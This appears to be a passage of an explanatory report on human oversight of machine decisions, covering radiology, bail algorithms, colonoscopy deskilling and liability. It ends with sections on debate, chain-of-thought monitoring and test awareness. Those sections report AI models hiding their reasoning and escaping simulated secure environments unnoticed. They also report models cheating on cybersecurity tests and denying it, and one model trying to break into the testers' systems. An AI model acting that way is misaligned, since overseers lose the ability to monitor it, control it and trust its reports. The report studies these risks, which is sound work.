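A radiologist whose only mistake is to give good advice too little weight still gains something from it, but counting the same evidence twice can make the advice harmful. An ideal reader who avoided both mistakes would have been more accurate than 86 percent of the radiologists and more accurate than the AI.

This finding is compatible with the trials in which doctors followed the machine's planted errors. Those trials measure what happens when the machine is wrong, and even a doctor who gives a good machine exactly the weight it deserves will follow some of its errors. Following an error is therefore weak evidence that she trusts the machine too much overall. The doctors in Pakistan could still have trusted a bad system too much, even though the radiologists trusted a good one too little on average.

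*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) examines whether it is possible to predict which radiologists benefit from AI, using data on 140 participants in the same research. AI reduced some radiologists' average error by 1.4 points on a 100-point scale and increased others' by 1.3. Years of experience, specialization in chest radiology and familiarity with AI did not predict who would benefit.

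Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from AI either. They can seem to gain more when skill and the AI's effect are measured on the same cases, because a radiologist who has bad luck on those cases without AI will look weak, and will probably do better on them the next time whether or not AI helps her. When Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on another, the pattern disappeared. Experience did matter in Dratsch's experiment, but he measured how far wrong advice misled people, while Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of mostly sound advice.

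In breast screening, radiologists and AI can do well together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, software first scored each mammogram for risk. Usually one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to help them. The software therefore did more than advise the radiologists, because its risk scores also determined where they spent their time. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group. The AI group also required 44 percent less reading and had no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings. The trial did not test the software alone, so it did not establish how much the radiologists added.

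### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended release or detention for each defendant. The judges overrode it in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

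Bail suits this kind of study better than sentencing does. The law tells bail judges to consider only whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, so researchers can check their predictions against what released defendants do. But nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The court assigned judges almost at random, so they saw similar defendants, and the economists used the records of people freed by the more lenient judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved.

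They also compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't score badly just for being lenient. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared misconduct among those 80 with misconduct among the 80 the algorithm rated safest.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Almost 70 percent did no better than if they had picked which cases to override at random.

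The better judges had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often for similar defendants, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

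By contrast, judges in a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seem to have made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 1,891 first arrests. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a risk assessment's scores and its recommendation of either cash bail or release without payment. Judges departed from the recommendation in 30 percent of cases when they hadn't seen it and in about 25 percent when they had. Seeing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. Following the algorithm every time would have made the decisions worse, because it recommended cash bail for many people who would have stayed out of trouble. The data are interim, and the paper uses them to illustrate its method.

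The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because only the first held the release rate constant. In the Dane County cases that the judge decided without the assessment, the algorithm recommended cash bail for 36.5 percent of defendants and the judge imposed it on 25.2 percent. Only about 5 percent of all defendants were later arrested for a violent crime. By that measure, a rule that recommends cash bail for 36.5 percent of defendants will be wrong about at least 31 percent of all defendants, however well it ranks them by risk. The trial shows that the recommendations were harsh, which is a good reason for a judge to override them, but it doesn't show that the judge could tell dangerous defendants from safe ones better than the scores could.

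Whether the algorithm was too harsh depends on how much worse it is to miss an offender than to demand cash bail unnecessarily. For violent crime, the judge did better in the data unless missing an offender is more than about three times as bad. Many voters would probably say that it is. The city's algorithm may also have been better, since its developers built and tested it on local defendants.

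Fear of blame, as well as accuracy, affects when judges override a recommendation. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which bail judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright suggests that it made leniency less risky for the judge, presumably because the judge could point to it if the defendant later committed a crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing reelection followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so detaining more people did not make the public noticeably safer.

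Risk scores may matter less than their supporters or critics expect. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds that the tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Do experts lose their skill?

A person can overrule a machine for good reason only if she can still do the work herself. During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had begun using such a system. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies done without AI before the system arrived, and in 22.4 percent of those done without it afterwards.

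This was a before-and-after comparison, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. A Norwegian study then followed the same doctors through three periods: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, report how often 13 doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 5,013 colonoscopies:

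| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting change in either group, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor learned from the machine.

The Polish researchers counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegians ignored polyps under 5 millimeters, which are the easiest to miss. A doctor who had stopped looking carefully for tiny growths would therefore score worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were also still learning. By the last period they had been in the study for about two years on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

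Chance may also explain part of the difference. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 27 percent. The Norwegian results make a fall that large unlikely, but both studies are consistent with a fall of 10 or 15 percent, so some loss of skill remains plausible. Neither study provides much evidence about doctors who have used AI for ten years, or who trained with it from the start.

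### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that these policies require people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people are mostly unable to do. He also argues that the policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about an unreliable system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and it can blame that person when something goes wrong.

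In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin sentencing case, the court had doubts about COMPAS but let judges see its scores as long as they reached their own decisions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to show that the algorithm suits the task and that the proposed oversight works in practice.

Defenders of oversight can reply that the results were poor because the overseers' jobs were badly designed. The doctors in the 2024 trial had a chat window and little guidance, and the Dane County judge had a recommendation that was already harsh. When Everett and colleagues changed how doctors used a similar model on the same cases, the doctors regained most of the lost benefit. The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, one of Agarwal's coauthors, propose dividing the work between radiologists and AI instead of having AI assist with everything, according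 to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'*. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer.

This reply is right that people's performance is not fixed, and Green's claim about their inability is too sweeping. One bail judge in ten beat the algorithm. But most of the designs that worked did so by getting people to use more of the machine's advice, or by using software to set how much human attention each case received. None of these studies shows that letting an ordinary expert overrule a better machine makes the decisions more accurate. Agarwal's proposal would remove the human from many cases, which a law requiring human review of every case would forbid.

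The reply is also a weak defense of laws like Article 14, which guarantee the power to override but not the skill to use it well. In the mid-Atlantic city, the judges who chose their overrides no better than chance had the same authority as the few who beat the algorithm.

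## What oversight works when the overseer is less skilled than the machine?

Most of the bail judges who overrode the algorithm made the results worse, because they were trying to beat it at prediction, the task it did best. An overseer who is worse at diagnosis than a machine can still catch its mistakes in other ways. She can look up how often it has been wrong, notice that a patient is unlike anyone it was tested on, or find out months later what the patient really had.

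### Checks that need no superior skill

A hospital manager who can't read a scan can still compare an error rate of 2 percent with one of 5 percent and ask whether the test patients resembled her own. She needs figures from someone other than the seller, and independent testers can't produce them without access to the system. In the draft note to Rule 707 that Furman presents, the committee mentions research licenses as one way to provide that access. A body such as NICE could insist on access before giving the endorsement that Berz would require. Stored records also help, because they let an expert rerun a case years later and see where it went wrong.

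A doctor can also record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. Going first did not make doctors more accurate in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but it does show what the doctor and the machine each contribute. Chanda and colleagues needed the doctors' initial answers to count how many changed from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, because of CORA's advice. A hospital could do this for one scan in 20. The doctor would read the scan alone, then look at the machine's answer before anyone acted, so the patient would still benefit from both.

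Requiring a reason for each override could separate good overrides from bad ones. The expert in the running example overrode the machine in 60 of 1,000 cases and was right in 36, which raised the number of correct answers from 900 to 912. Suppose that in 30 of these cases she named a fact the machine lacked, such as a recent operation, and was right in 24. In the other 30 she wrote only that she disagreed, and was right in 12. If the hospital let her override only when she could name such a fact, the number of correct answers would rise to 918. These numbers are invented. It is unclear how well the rule would work on a busy ward, where doctors might enter any reason the software accepts or stop overriding the machine altogether.

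An auditor can check a random sample for cases in which the doctor and the machine agree but are both wrong. Reasons for overrides give no information about these cases. Suppose a machine clears 10,000 scans a month, and validation showed that 0.5 percent of the scans it clears contain a bleed. If the auditor checks 500 of them a month, she should find two or three missed bleeds, or seven or eight if a software update triples the error rate. One bad month could be bad luck, but over three months she would expect about 22 missed bleeds at the tripled rate, compared with seven or eight at the original rate, and a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

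The auditor needs a more reliable check than a quick second look, because her own mistakes would otherwise outnumber the machine's. She might use a panel of specialists, a repeat scan, or the patient's records from six months later. These are too slow or expensive to use for all 10,000 patients, but not for 500.

### The final results of MASAI

Human effort is also more useful in some cases than in others. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers used software to choose which mammograms got a second reader. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the trial's main outcome, the number of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

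| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent less reading, which implies that only about one in eight of their mammograms got a second reader.

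Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the comparison group. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20 percent, and they only just succeeded, since their results are consistent with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues describe this difference without testing it.

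The improvement in the share of cancers found is better established. It came mainly from finding more cancers at screening, about 76 more going by the published percentages, and much less from fewer cancers appearing later. Radiologists might have found some of the extra cancers at the next screening anyway. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Most were small invasive cancers, which makes early detection more likely to help, but two years of follow-up is too short to show whether it did.

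Even so, the radiologists maintained or improved the results with much less work, without having to read mammograms better than the software. The remaining danger is a cancer that the software scores as low risk. Only one radiologist will see that mammogram, and automation bias may make her look less carefully. A screening program could check for this by sending a small random sample of low-risk mammograms to two readers who don't know the score.

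### Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau's remedies

Froomkin and colleagues considered several remedies for over-reliance on machines and found fault with all of them, including the one they chose.

One option they consider is a control group of patients whom doctors diagnose without the machine. They think this is probably hopeless, because those patients would knowingly get worse care, and nobody could say how large the group should be or how long to keep it. MASAI's researchers could assign 106,000 women at random because they did not yet know which method was better. A hospital can still get much of the same information, without withholding anything from patients, by having doctors read a sample of scans before seeing the machine's answers.

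Another way to oversee a more skilled machine is to use competing systems, much as weather forecasters combine several models of a hurricane. Suppose two systems are each wrong on 10 percent of scans. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1 percent of scans, and they disagree on 18 percent, which a doctor can examine. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong on 5 percent and they disagree on 10 percent. Systems trained on the same medical records will probably share many mistakes. Training each on different records would make them more independent but less accurate, because each would have fewer records to learn from.

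Froomkin and colleagues also doubt that the market would support several systems. Developing one is expensive and running it is cheap, which favors a single large supplier, and companies guard their data. They suggest the law might have to make companies license their data to rivals. This problem seems less serious now that several companies sell general models that can diagnose. A hospital would still need a rule for deciding which system to follow when they disagree, and a doctor would need protection from a lawsuit if she reasonably chose the wrong one.

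A tax on machine diagnosis could also pay for a corps of expert radiologists, who would check the machines' accuracy, label images from new scanners, do research and respond to emergencies. Froomkin and colleagues see some appeal in this because it would cost less than preserving the whole profession, but they think it would be hard to decide how large the corps should be and to recruit people trained in both medicine and machine learning.

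Random sampling makes it easier to decide how large the corps should be. If machines read 20 million scans a year and the corps checked 1 percent of them with panels of three, its members would do 600,000 readings a year. At 10,000 readings per person, that would take 60 radiologists. The regular work would also keep them in practice, while a reserve that waited for emergencies would lose its skill.

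Froomkin and colleagues prefer a standard of care that requires both a machine and meaningful review by a doctor. A patient could not win a lawsuit merely by showing that the doctor had departed from the machine's answer, but the doctor would still have to justify her decision in the ordinary way. They considered excusing every override that was not grossly negligent, but thought this would encourage too many overrides. They leave the courts to decide what counts as meaningful review.

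They admit that this solution is expensive, since the hospital pays for the machine and saves nothing on doctors, and some patients may be unable to afford the resulting care. Suppose the machine costs $5 a scan and a radiologist's review costs $40, so that reviewing a million scans adds $40 million. If the machine is wrong about 20,000 scans and the radiologists correct a net 1,000, each correction costs $40,000, which is a good price for preventing a serious brain injury. But if they overturn as many right answers as wrong ones, the hospital has paid $40 million for nothing. Trials of doctors working with better machines show that this is a real possibility.

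The proposal's main purpose is to keep producing human judgments that doctors and future machines can learn from. Reviewing every scan seems wasteful for that purpose, because a well-chosen sample would supply much of the same knowledge. The hospital could spend the rest of its radiologists' time on scans where a second opinion is likely to help.

### Blame without control

A standard that requires a doctor's review also keeps a doctor available to blame. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. A radiologist who must approve 100 machine readings an hour has almost no chance of catching an error, but her signature protects the hospital that set the pace and the company that built the system.

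*Enterprise liability* would make the organization pay for harm caused by its work, without requiring the patient to prove that a particular person was careless. The hospital is a sensible target because it buys the system, decides how much time doctors have, keeps the records, and can insure itself. In the running example, a hospital that paid for every mistake would save money by letting the expert keep overriding the machine, because her overrides prevent 12 mistakes in every 1,000 cases.

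Such a rule would have to cover people's mistakes as well as machines'. Suppose that in 1,000 cases doctors make 50 harmful mistakes and a machine makes 20, but patients can prove negligence in only ten of the doctors' mistakes. If the hospital had to pay for every machine mistake but only for doctors' mistakes where negligence was proved, it would pay for 20 with the machine and ten with the doctors. It would then have a financial reason to keep using the doctors, even though they harm more patients.

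Enterprise liability has drawbacks. Hospitals would pass on the cost of mistakes that nobody could have avoided, and a small clinic that could not afford the insurance might drop a useful system. Patients would still have to discover the mistake and show that it harmed them. The case for the rule is strongest when the organization has left its staff no realistic way to prevent the mistake.

Developers control things that hospitals can't, such as the training data and software updates. Froomkin and colleagues point out that product liability law is an awkward fit for developers. Courts commonly hold a manufacturer liable for a production error even if it was careful, but a design error is often much harder to prove, and it is unclear whether a badly chosen set of training images would count as a production error or a design error. One reasonable arrangement would let the patient recover damages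 from the hospital, which could then recover them from the developer if the fault lay in the system. The hospital has the contract, the logs and the money to pursue that claim. The doctor should remain answerable for what she controls, such as signing a report on a scan she never opened.

### Can a weaker judge choose between two stronger AIs?

Researchers who work on advanced AI face a harder version of the same problem. They want to know how to supervise a system that is better than its supervisors at most of what matters, which they call *scalable oversight*. In one proposal, *debate*, two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides between them, as in a trial with opposing experts. Proponents hope that a judge who could not find a flaw herself will recognize it when the opposing system points it out.

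In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on technical subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each copy argued for a different statement, in three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements instead, accuracy hardly changed, going from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

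The judges in the debates still did poorly, since a coin toss would be right half the time. The single adviser also argued for the false statement in about half the sessions, so it is a poor comparison for a machine that gives its best answer. Someone who accepted every answer from a system that was right 90 percent of the time would do far better than these judges. Debate is more useful when nobody has measured the system's accuracy, or when the system might be arguing for something false.

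The improvement also may not carry over to related questions. Carro and colleagues report that it does, but accuracy on those questions rose only from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Combining several people's answers by weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Discussion was riskier because, in panels of similar judges, minority members who were right gave up their answers more often than those who were wrong, though the pattern reversed in diverse panels.

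Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI would be cheaper, but the results were inconsistent. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Earlier experiments reviewed by Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently do better than having the judge answer the question directly. Debaters trained with a weaker AI as judge also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

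### Reading a machine's reasoning

Many advanced models write out a *chain of thought*, working through a problem in text before they answer. Overseers read this text, or have another AI read it, for signs that the model is doing something it shouldn't. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, assessed such methods, drawing on interviews with 25 experts. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current oversight largely works but depends on features of today's models that are likely to disappear.

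By December some had already weakened. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes results from pre-release tests of models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the full report on those tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the changes came "faster than we anticipated".

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, with no visible working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take about six minutes. An overseer who relies on the written steps would have nothing to check.

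Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March, OpenAI had described their poor control as good news in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In AISI's later tests, recent models were better at leaving out specified content when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't measure how often models hide their reasoning without such instructions. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by OpenAI researchers, concludes from imperfect measures that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

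An overseer can instead watch what a system does, but this does not always work. Researchers switched off Claude Mythos 5.2's safeguards and told it to escape from AISI's simulated secure environments, while a monitor watched only its actions. The model still refused in 64 percent of all runs. When it did try to escape from the weakest environment, it succeeded without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

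A court that can't trust a machine's stated reasons may also struggle to assign blame. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They cite incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. A court may be able to learn from logs what an agent did, but without a reliable record of the agent's reasoning, it is harder to tell whether the developer should have foreseen the danger.

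### When the machine can recognize a test

Legal checks that measure a machine's accuracy do not depend on what the machine writes about itself, but they work only if someone eventually learns the right answer and the machine does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

Software that reads mammograms meets both conditions fairly well. A biopsy can show who was right, and the program cannot tell whether an image comes from a clinic or a test. By contrast, AISI reports that the most advanced general models increasingly recognize tests and adjust their behavior. When the institute tested five of them for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI recounts that on one task, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service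 to try to get into the institute's testing systems.

The system that identified horses by a copyright tag learned that shortcut by accident from its training photographs. A capable agent can search for shortcuts deliberately, so its score may measure how well it gets around the test. A judge could then infer little from the test's error rate about how often the agent errs in its ordinary work.

Auditing a random sample of real cases avoids part of this problem, because the system can't easily tell which cases someone will check later. But the auditor still needs a right answer to compare with the machine's. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) describes debates on subjective questions where neither the judge nor the debaters had a right answer to refer to, so the researchers could not calculate the judge's accuracy. An auditor can't calculate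 a machine's accuracy on prison sentences either, but can check whether it gives similar offenders similar sentences.

Sampling also suits mistakes that are frequent and each do limited harm, such as missed bleeds. An auditor who checks one action in 100 has a 99 percent chance of missing a single disastrous action, and if she does find it, the harm may already be done.
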